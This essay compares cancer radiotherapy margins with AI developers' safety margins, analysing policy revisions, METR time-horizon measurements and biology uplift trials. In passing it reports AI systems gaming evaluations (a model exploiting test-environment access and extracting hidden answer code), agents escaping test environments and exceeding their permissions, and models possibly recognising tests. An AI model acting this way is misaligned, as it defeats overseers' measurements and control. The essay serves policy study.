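The strongest evidence that smaller margins help patients comes from MIRAGE, a randomised trial at the University of California, Los Angeles. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging–Guided vs Computed Tomography–Guided Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Kishan, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports on 156 men treated with five large doses of radiation. For half of them, staff used CT scans and implanted markers to line up the beam, with a 4-millimetre margin. For the others, they used a machine with a built-in MRI scanner and a 2-millimetre margin.

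The MRI machine also reduced errors other than the one in lining up the beam. It imaged the prostate four times a second during treatment and stopped the beam if more than a tenth of the prostate moved outside a 3-millimetre boundary. In the CT group, staff did not monitor movement once the beam was on. Doctors in the MRI group also matched their detailed diagnostic scans to another MRI scan instead of a CT scan, which reduced the error in the outline.

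Kishan and colleagues published the three-month results, and Urology Times' *Amar Kishan, MD, shares 2-year data on MRI-guided vs CT-guided SBRT* (2025) gives the later urinary figures.

| | CT, 4 mm margin | MRI, 2 mm margin |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or worse urinary side effects within three months | 43.4% | 24.4% |
| Moderate or worse bowel side effects within three months | 10.5% | 0% |
| Average fall in patients' own bowel score after one month | 18.2 points | 4.1 points |
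| Moderate or worse urinary side effects at two years | 51% | 27% |

Patients' own bowel scores no longer differed significantly between the groups at three months. However, UroToday's *MRI-guided versus CT-guided SBRT for prostate cancer* (2024) reports significantly better bowel and sexual outcomes in the MRI group at two years, again based on patients' answers.

The true benefit may be smaller than the early figures suggest. The doctors who scored the main outcome knew which treatment each man had received. The team had planned for 300 men but stopped recruiting after a strong interim result among the first 100, when the rates of urinary side effects were 47.1 percent in the CT group and 22.4 percent in the MRI group. Trials that stop early because of a striking result tend to overestimate the effect. Subtracting the interim counts from the final ones leaves 9 of 25 men with urinary side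 effects in the CT group (36 percent) and 8 of 29 in the MRI group (28 percent). These groups are too small to settle the matter, but the narrower gap suggests a more modest effect.

Besides the margin, the two machines differed in how they shaped the beam and in session length, which was typically about 19 minutes after imaging with MRI and 4 minutes with CT. Kishan and colleagues think the smaller margin probably explains the benefit directly, which is plausible because the side effects fell in the organs that the margin overlaps. MRI made the smaller margin possible, but using MRI with the old margin would have exposed nearly as much of the bladder and rectum as before.

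### Whether the smaller margin lets cancer return

MIRAGE has not yet shown whether these gains come with more recurrences. No comparison of tumour control from the trial appears to have been published. The last patients joined in October 2021, so a full five-year comparison is only now becoming possible.

Even then, the trial may be too small. In *A Phase III randomized controlled trial of Stereotactic Body Radiotherapy*, a trial of 874 men, 95.8 percent of those given about five large doses were free of PSA recurrence after five years, compared with 94.6 percent of those given conventional radiotherapy. If wider margins keep 95 percent of men free of recurrence, researchers would need about 430 men in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall to 90 percent. With 78 in each group, as in MIRAGE, they could reliably detect only a fall to about 81 percent. They would probably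 notice a loss as large as the one in Brussels, but could easily miss a smaller one.

The best randomised evidence on tumour control comes from a British trial. Murray, Griffin and colleagues (2020), in *A randomised assessment of image guided radiotherapy within a phase 3 trial*, compared standard and reduced margins under daily imaging, and included a group without daily imaging. The doctors used three nested target volumes. The standard margins behind the prostate, next to the rectum, were 10, 5 and 0 millimetres for these volumes, and the reduced margins were 6, 3 and 0.

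| | Men | Free of recurrence after five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No daily imaging, standard margins | 48 | 91.1% | 78% to 97% |
| Daily imaging, standard margins | 137 | 85.2% | 78% to 90% |
| Daily imaging, reduced margins | 108 | 93.1% | 86% to 97% |

The men with reduced margins did at least as well as the others. Their control rate was 8 percentage points higher, but chance probably explains much of that gap, since it would be surprising if a smaller margin improved control that much, and the team had designed the trial to measure side effects. Still, the result makes it look unlikely that a moderate cut in margins would lower control by 22 points. Only nine of the 33 men whose treatment failed had a recorded recurrence in or near the prostate, where a missed edge would be most likely to show.

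The British patients also benefited less than the men in MIRAGE. Reduced margins lowered the average dose to the surface of the rectum from 33.9 to 28.9 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, but most side effects did not fall significantly. They were already rare. Two years after treatment, only 13 of 274 men had moderate or worse bladder or bowel problems. MIRAGE used much larger doses per session, and Murray and colleagues warn against applying their result to such treatments, where sparing healthy tissue may matter more.

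Cutting the margin therefore did most good where the margin was causing frequent harm and the new imaging had reduced several sources of error at once. In Brussels, the markers located the prostate precisely, but the narrow margins left little room for changes in its shape or movement during a session. MRI deals with more of these errors, but not all. The images in MIRAGE showed the prostate from the side, so they could not show movement to the left or right, and the beam could stay on after the prostate had moved slightly further than the 2-millimetre margin.

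Radiation in a wider margin may also kill cancer that no scan shows. Murray and colleagues note that smaller margins might lower the unplanned dose outside the prostate, and that earlier research had suggested that too little dose there could cause recurrence. In MIRAGE, the target was the prostate and the nearest centimetre of the seminal vesicles, with no separate allowance for cancer cells just beyond the prostate's edge. Yet MRI showed that the cancer had grown through that edge in about a quarter of the men. Any undetected cells there would be irradiated only because of the margin, and a sharper image of the prostate is no reason to think there are none.

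A small series presented to ASTRO, the American Society for Radiation Oncology, is mildly reassuring. With MRI guidance and an extra dose to the main tumour, an estimated 93 percent of men were free of PSA recurrence after five years. Biopsies of 11 men found remaining cancer in two, both times inside the area given the extra dose, so the beam had probably not missed it. But the series had no comparison group, and a prostate biopsy would not find cancer cells left outside the prostate.

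Even a small rise in recurrences could outweigh the benefit. In MIRAGE, the MRI group had 19 fewer men per 100 with moderate or worse urinary side effects in the first three months. If a patient considers a recurrence ten times as bad as such a side effect, two extra recurrences per 100 men would cancel that benefit. A trial would need more than 2,000 men in each group to detect a rise from five recurrences per 100 to seven.

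## The margins AI developers have promised and how they have changed

Unlike cancer doctors, AI developers have no count of injuries by which to judge a thinner margin. The best evidence about their margins comes from their written safety policies, which they revise often and mostly in public. Most of these policies call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. Anthropic set one of its thresholds at the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use weapons such as biological ones.

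A developer can add a margin by testing a model early, while it would still need more computing power or more months of work to become dangerous. It can also use precautionary classification, which means treating a model as past a threshold whenever tests can't show that it is below, or use stronger safeguards than the model's measured ability requires. Since 2023, Anthropic has dropped its fixed early-testing buffer and its general promise of precautionary classification. It did not claim in either case that its tests had become precise enough to make these margins unnecessary.

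### Testing before the danger point

Serious tests take weeks, and a model can keep improving between them. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic therefore planned tests that would give a warning below the level of ability it feared. It aimed for a gap of 6× in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithms. It planned to test again after every 4× increase, and at least every three months.

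Suppose a model would trigger the warning at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 600. In the worst case, Anthropic tests it at 99 units, finds nothing, and tests it again at 396. The model triggers the warning on the second test and would still need about 1.5 times as much compute to become dangerous.

That remaining factor of 1.5 also had to cover improvements in prompts, tools and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). If three months of such improvements have the same effect as 1.3× the compute, the worst case is 4 × 1.3, or 5.2×, which is within the buffer. At that rate, six months of improvements have the effect of about 1.7× the compute, so the worst case is 6.8×, which would put the model past the danger point before the next test.

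In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the 6× buffer. It admitted at the time that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer and had relied on rough predictions instead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the shorter interval had made teams test often at the expense of testing well, and that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be.

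So Anthropic dropped the 6× figure because its measurements were poor. Poor measurement normally calls for a larger margin, and a rule-maker who doesn't know the right size can still choose a generous one, as the Basel Committee did with its multiplier of three. But Anthropic's buffer was harder to apply than a multiplier, because the company had to know what a model trained with six times as much compute could do. Keeping the 6× promise without being able to check it might have given false reassurance.

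The margin that replaced it had no fixed size. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), testers had to forecast informally how much the results would improve with more training and better techniques before the next full round of tests. They also had to leave headroom in case someone stole the model and improved it. If a model was only just below a threshold, the company could limit further training to less than the usual 4×. Outsiders can't easily tell how large these margins are or whether they have shrunk.

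Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, promised a similar buffer in its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024. It aimed to test models after every 6× increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning, and to set the tests to flag any model that might become dangerous before the next round. The tests therefore had to give warning at least 6× in effective compute ahead of the danger. Anthropic used the same number for the size of its buffer rather than the interval between tests. Google DeepMind described its buffer again in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* in April 2025.

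### When tests can't rule out a danger

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to show that a model was "sufficiently below" each threshold. This took tests that gave strong evidence the model lacked the dangerous skills, and a convincing case that Anthropic had not overlooked a major threat. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it would treat the model as past the threshold and apply the next level of safeguards. It expected that there might be a substantial period when nobody could show that a model was close to the threshold or rule that out.

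With this kind of rule, the margin depends on the test's error. Suppose a developer scores dangerous ability on a scale where the threshold is 100, and wants to be 95 percent sure that a model is below it. A model scores 80 on a test whose error has a standard deviation of 15. The developer must add 1.64 × 15, or about 25 points, to the score, which brings it to 105, so the model gets the stronger safeguards. If a better test cuts the standard deviation to 5 and the score stays at 80, the developer adds only about 8 points, and the model doesn't get the stronger safeguards. If the model scores 95 on the better test, it still needs them.

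Better measurement can therefore loosen a precautionary rule without anyone rewriting it. Whether this is safe depends on whether the 5-point error accounts for abilities the test failed to bring out. If it doesn't, the developer has based the new margin only on the uncertainty it measured.

In May 2025, Anthropic used the rule for Claude Opus 4, applying a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). These include tighter security and classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the lower level because its tests led it to judge that model far enough below the threshold. A blanket rule would have required the same safeguards for both models.

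OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels. A model rated "High" needs strong safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity, also as a precaution.

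Six months later, OpenAI applied the same approach to its upper level, Critical. *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at this level. OpenAI paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it named Astra the first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model to selected organisations, but reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

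The precaution for Astra was based on doubt, and a finding that the danger was real followed three and a half weeks later. No such finding had followed for Claude Opus 4 by February 2026. These precautions are meant to protect people while the answer is unknown, so neither result shows that they were a mistake. It also matters how much a false alarm costs, and Anthropic (2026) found that it could run the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost.

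### Safeguards ahead of the evidence

Anthropic also used easy tests as a margin for AI models that do AI research. One threshold in version 2.2 was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. To show that a model was below it, Anthropic only had to show that the model could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take two to eight hours. A model that fails at such tasks is unlikely to be able to replace a researcher, so the test left a margin below the threshold that nobody had to measure.

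A gap like this disappears as models improve. Once models can do the programming tasks, the developer has to test for the threshold itself, which takes more judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic then added a different margin by supplying much of the protection required for a model past the threshold without first finding that the model needed it. The main additional requirement for such a model was a written case explaining how Anthropic had reduced the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

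In Europe, developers can't rely only on margins of their own design. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires a safety margin by name. Signatories have to include it when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and it has to take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

- the sources of the risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment
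- the assessment, including tests that don't bring out a model's full ability and the past accuracy of similar assessments
- the safeguards, which people may find ways around.

Using the past accuracy of assessments resembles how Benjamin and colleagues estimated hidden risk in rockets. The Code covers more than measurement error, but it sets no minimum margin and requires only that the margin be appropriate for the risk. Two developers could therefore comply while using very different margins.

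Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, while Meta refused. Anthropic handles its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so changing its voluntary policy doesn't release it from the European requirement.

### What Anthropic rewrote in 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0. It then made four smaller revisions, ending with version 3.4 on 8 July. The table compares the main clauses.

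| Subject | Version 2.2 | Versions 3.0 to 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about whether a model is past a threshold | Treat the model as past it | No such rule; Anthropic reports whether it believes the model has crossed |
| Timing | Full tests after a 4× rise in effective compute or six months of other improvements | A Risk Report every three to six months, and a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model |
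| Safeguards not ready | Use interim measures or withdraw the model; pause training of equally capable models until security is ready | Delay promised only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Help for novices making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft by states | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry |
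| Automated AI research | Two thresholds, the lower one at an entry-level researcher's work | One threshold, at a doubling of the pace of progress |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Dropped |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Covered under automated research | Has its own threshold |
| Outside scrutiny | Anthropic asks experts for comments | Published outside review in some cases, or at the request of a trust that oversees the company |

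Version 3 also added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals. One goal was to build a system that matches all the outside hackers in Anthropic's reward programme combined at finding ways around its weapons classifiers. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks this goal as complete in October 2026, almost three months early. The Roadmap can strengthen safeguards, but missing a goal doesn't stop a release.

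The two promises to delay cover only part of what version 2.2 covered. The first applies if Anthropic has, or is about to build, a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and is clearly ahead of its competitors. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has shown that it has contained the risk of catastrophe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. If two competitors are careful and a third is careless, neither promise applies. Since version 3.1, Anthropic has also stated that it may pause in other circumstances.

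Anthropic gave several reasons for the rewrite. It had found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence of high risk either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had done little, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

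The ambiguity explains why the thresholds were poor triggers for a pause, but not why Anthropic removed the rule that a model it can't clear counts as past the threshold, since that rule was written for ambiguous results. The stronger explanation is that the rule became harder to follow. Anthropic could treat doubt as danger at ASL-3 without stopping work, but at the next levels the same rule might have meant stopping. As Karnofsky described, that put pressure on the company to find that risks were low.

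Williams and Freund of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had not lowered any existing safeguards but had weakened its commitments to future ones. They were more worried at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause. They became more positive because the new reports also cover models that Anthropic uses only internally, and because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

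Williams and Freund also pointed out that the old promise had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version of its policy on, it could consider doing so if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 had a similar clause. For Williams and Freund, the important change was that Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards and might lower them if competitors had weaker ones, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

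The blogger thezvi was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He welcomed the company's openness about the change but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on, which would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust each other. This also reduces the margin, because a conditional promise protects people only if they expect the developer to keep it when the condition arises.

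### Thresholds that moved

The later revisions moved some thresholds. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons was the ability to significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support cause harm far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May 2026, the threshold has required that a model be able to stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, all the way from designing a weapon to spreading it, but the harm only has to be comparable to that of COVID-19.

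The new threshold therefore requires more ability but less harm. A model that greatly speeds up an expert team but can't replace the specialist could have crossed the old threshold but be below the new one. Anthropic said the revision better matched the danger it was worried about. That may be right, but the change means that a finding of "not crossed" from before May 2026 isn't comparable with one made afterwards.

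Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that its threshold for automated research refers to a doubling of the pace of AI progress. If progress normally amounts to a 9× increase in effective compute each year, a doubled pace means two years of progress in one, or an 81× increase (9 × 9). Doubling the productivity of Anthropic's researchers would not be enough, because twice the research effort needn't produce twice the progress.

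In July, Anthropic also decided that AI would not cross the threshold if it only made up for a slowdown in progress, because whatever caused the slowdown might continue to offset the help from AI. For example, if progress would have slowed to 3× a year without AI's help and AI tools bring it back to 9×, AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. This decision fits the threshold's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration. It also lets AI do a very large share of the research before the threshold applies.

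Four months later, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, Anthropic reported that it had reached this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes an amended prospectus of 10 November, in which the company said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

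The two statements are compatible because version 3.4 counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Like the 2023 buffer, this provides a margin in time, since the company declares the threshold met before any single model has clearly met it. Under version 2.2, Anthropic might have treated Mythos 5.2 as past a threshold because its assessment was uncertain. The nearest equivalent threshold in that version, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, required security against theft by states. Under version 3.4, a finding that the threshold has been met calls for measures such as better monitoring and outside review, and for a delay only if one of the two conditions about competitors holds.

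METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) describes a related METR analysis, which found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

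The policy defines doubling slightly differently. Anthropic compares its pace with both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help, and automation has to be a plausible cause. Anthropic also removed a good deal from the published METR analysis, which makes the figure hard for others to check.

The November finding somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that a company reports high risk more readily when the report doesn't force it to stop. But the prospectus gave Anthropic another motive to report high risk, because a company that sells shares can face legal claims if it hides a known risk from investors.

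### Whether finer tests replaced the margins

American reactor operators cut a margin after showing that their flow meters had become more accurate. AI developers would have done the same with their tests if better tests had replaced blanket margins, but Anthropic's main cuts don't fit that pattern. It dropped the 6× buffer because it couldn't predict the right size, and version 3.0 followed two years in which its thresholds had proved harder to test than expected. These reasons come mainly from Anthropic itself, but it had little to gain from exaggerating how poor its tests were.

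New evidence or closer analysis did change protection in several narrower cases.

| Case | Finding | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold for models that survive and copy themselves without help, October 2024 | The abilities first specified did not call for ASL-3 | Looser: reaching them leads only to more testing and preparation |
| Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Theft by insiders adds little to the risk of weapons misuse | Looser: the standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
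| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Far enough below the weapons threshold | Looser than for Claude Opus 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Hard to show that it could not replace a junior researcher | Tighter: a published report on sabotage risk |
| GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Critical cyber ability not ruled out, then found | Tighter: restricted access |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Tighter: OpenAI shelved the release |

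Only the decision about Claude Sonnet 4 clearly loosened protection on the basis of a model's test results. The other two cases of loosening came from reconsidering how harm might happen. In one of them, Anthropic argued that a would-be weapon maker is more likely to trick a model into answering than to steal it. Anthropic loosened its standard eight days before it began applying the standard to Claude Opus 4. The argument is reasonable, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic narrowing the standard to what it could meet.

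GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a test leading to tighter protection. OpenAI had planned to release the model publicly in October. On 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments more than once that summer, so the tests were probably not the only reason.

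Capability thresholds also don't cover the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra. The tests concerned what the model did without permission, and a model can be well below every threshold for weapons or hacking and still ignore its instructions. A larger buffer before those thresholds would not have revealed this, but a general delay before release might have, because it gives testers time to find problems they weren't looking for.

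These cases are too few to tell which direction is more common. Developers are likely to announce that a model needed special protection, but a model that passed its tests and received ordinary safeguards attracts little attention. Each time developers release such a model, they make a small decision to rely on a measurement, and outsiders can rarely tell how close the model came to failing.

Version 3 also changed how Anthropic deals with what its tests may miss. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists ways its argument about misaligned models could fail. For example, the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, or might recognise more often that they are being tested. Readers learn more from such a list than they did from an unexplained buffer. But the policy doesn't require Anthropic to add any particular amount of extra protection against these possible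 failures.

### A margin in time

In November 2026, Anthropic added a margin that its policy didn't require. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that the company raised the standard of safety and security it must meet before it trains its next generation of models. It postponed that training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. The company said that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

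The six-week delay shows that a developer can keep a safety margin it has not promised. But outsiders can't rely much on such a margin, because the company chose its length and can choose a different one next time. The wait was still a substantial sacrifice, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

Anthropic's chief executive wants the law to impose some of these limits on every developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the companies. It also proposes controlling the pace of development and setting speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over the work of improving AI. Anthropic's main objection to pausing alone was that it would lose its place, but no company would lose its place by keeping a margin if all faced the same limits.

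A buffer stated in computing power runs out sooner when progress is faster. At the 9× a year in the earlier example, a model would take almost ten months to use up a 6× buffer, so testing every six months would give a warning in time. At double that pace, it would take less than five months, and the model could pass both the warning level and the danger point between two tests.

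## How far AI evaluations can carry the weight of a smaller margin

A developer that keeps only a small buffer needs tests that show how close an AI model is to being dangerous. Bank models and flow meters had become more detailed or precise by the time they were used to justify smaller margins, but the best-known measure of AI ability has recently become less precise because AI models can now do most of the tasks it is based on.

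### Seven months of stated error

METR expresses a model's ability as a time horizon. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It records how consistently the model completes each one, then calculates the length of task the model would complete half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person needs, not how long the model takes.

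In June, METR (2026) put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time for leading models as four months, which lets us convert the error into months of progress:

months of progress = 4 × log₂(upper end ÷ estimate)

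Going from 11.3 to 40 hours takes 1.8 doublings, or about seven months. A rule that allowed for the stated error would therefore treat Sol like a model expected seven months later.

The interval doesn't account for how METR chose to score cheating. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some runs, Sol exploited its access to the test environment to learn how METR would check its work, and in one task it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures. The table shows how other scoring choices change the result, and how many months of progress would separate Sol from a hypothetical danger point of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work.

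| Reading of Sol's results | Time horizon | Months of progress above METR's standard estimate | Months of progress left before 160 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure (standard) | 11.3 hours | 0 | 15 |
| Upper end of the standard interval | 40 hours | 7 | 8 |
| METR discards runs with cheating | 71 hours | 11 | 5 |
| Cheating counts as success | over 270 hours | over 18 | already past |

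Counting the runs as either failures or successes requires guessing whether Sol could have solved those tasks honestly. Discarding them avoids the guess, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks and an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The right choice also depends on which danger is being assessed. If it is hacking, a model that finds a bug in the test environment has shown a relevant skill.

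METR considers none of these figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because other test scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement is reasonable, but a model could still depart suddenly from the trend.

*Think Fast*, which used data up to April 2026, forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median forecast was 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure for that model, released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end of that range exceeds the median forecast for 2028, so a developer that had set its margin by the forecast would have lost more than a year of expected warning.

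The stated error has also grown. METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, with an upper end of 5 hours 50 minutes, about four months of progress above the estimate. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, which puts the upper end almost ten months of progress above the estimate. Lee explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. A margin based on measured uncertainty should therefore have grown.

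Harder tasks can restore some of the precision. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these abilities in its full title as also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. A long horizon on coding tasks may therefore overstate what a model can do in open-ended research. Correcting the measurement could lower the estimated danger as well as raise it.

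### What a laboratory trial could rule out

Anthropic found that quick biology tests can no longer show whether a model is dangerous. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, according to an essay on METR's website by a researcher behind a laboratory trial (METR, 2026).

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through harmless tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models with their safety classifiers turned off. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

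The trial had too few successes to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group to finish. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If a developer's limit for adding safeguards is a tripling of that chance, the whole interval falls below it, so by this measure the models don't need them. If the limit is a doubling, the trial can't rule out that the models exceed it. A developer could rely on this result to forgo safeguards only if its limit were at least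 1.85 times the estimate (2.62 ÷ 1.42).

A larger trial would narrow the interval only slowly. Four times as many people would at best halve its width on a logarithmic scale, which would bring its upper end down to about 1.9. The actual reduction would be smaller, because some of the uncertainty comes from generalising from five tasks to others.

The choice of test matters more than the number of participants. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based problems as novices with only the internet, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This study measured accuracy and the other measured completed laboratory work, but a developer could use either to measure how much AI helps beginners. The two intervals don't overlap, and neither accounts for the error of choosing the wrong test.

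### Results that age quickly

The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results were published on 18 February 2026. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, was added partway through. By Lee's figures, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 3 hours on coding tasks, while Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month as the results, had one of 12 hours. The difference shows how much the leading models had improved by then, although it doesn't measure how much they help in a laboratory.

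A later analysis suggests that this matters for biology too. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Before starting the laboratory work in one task, participants had to choose the right materials, which they could do entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right ones. But many had also asked for wrong ones and then used those. Only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded.

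The success rate in the laboratory was therefore about 41 percent, not the 21 percent the original count implied. If all 60 had received correct advice and done equally well afterwards, about 25 would have succeeded. That is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may have been more able. Even so, bad advice provided some of the protection that seemed to come from the difficulty of laboratory work, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A developer that had relaxed its safeguards because of the trial would have been relying on a weakness in the models that has since partly disappeared.

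Trials can't keep up with every release. Four new leading models came out while this one was running, and according to METR's essay, it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests. If each trial took six months from start to publication, the latest results would describe models 6 to 12 months old. At four months per doubling, the leading time horizon would have grown to about three to eight times its earlier length in the meantime.

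The essay accepts this delay only where a developer can still tighten its safeguards after release and where the risk during the wait is tolerable. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter after bad trial results, but it can't add one to copies that people have already downloaded.

### What testers fail to bring out

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model with that ability may still fail if the testers don't find the right approach. Developers use the term "elicitation" for the effort to get the most out of a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 percent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several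 attempts.

Repeating the original test thousands of times would have produced a very precise estimate of about 5 percent. The interval around that estimate describes only how much the score varies when testers use the same method, so the ability the test missed would have remained part of the unmeasured risk. For this reason, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time result as a probable lower bound on what a model can do.

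Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. For misuse by people, they set a more achievable standard, which is that testers must find more of the model's abilities than an attacker could. Testers can use advantages an attacker lacks, such as a version of the model without safety training, but the developer has to stop attackers from stealing that version. Amateurs are easier to outdo than a government with its own specialists. The standard doesn't work for a model that acts on its own, which might use abilities that no human tester has found.

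The biology studies suggest that ordinary users don't get everything they could from a model. In Zhang's study, models working alone often did better than novices using them. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. People may learn to use the models better, and other companies may build tools that make this easier. A model can therefore become more dangerous after its release even if it doesn't change.

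### Models that recognise a test

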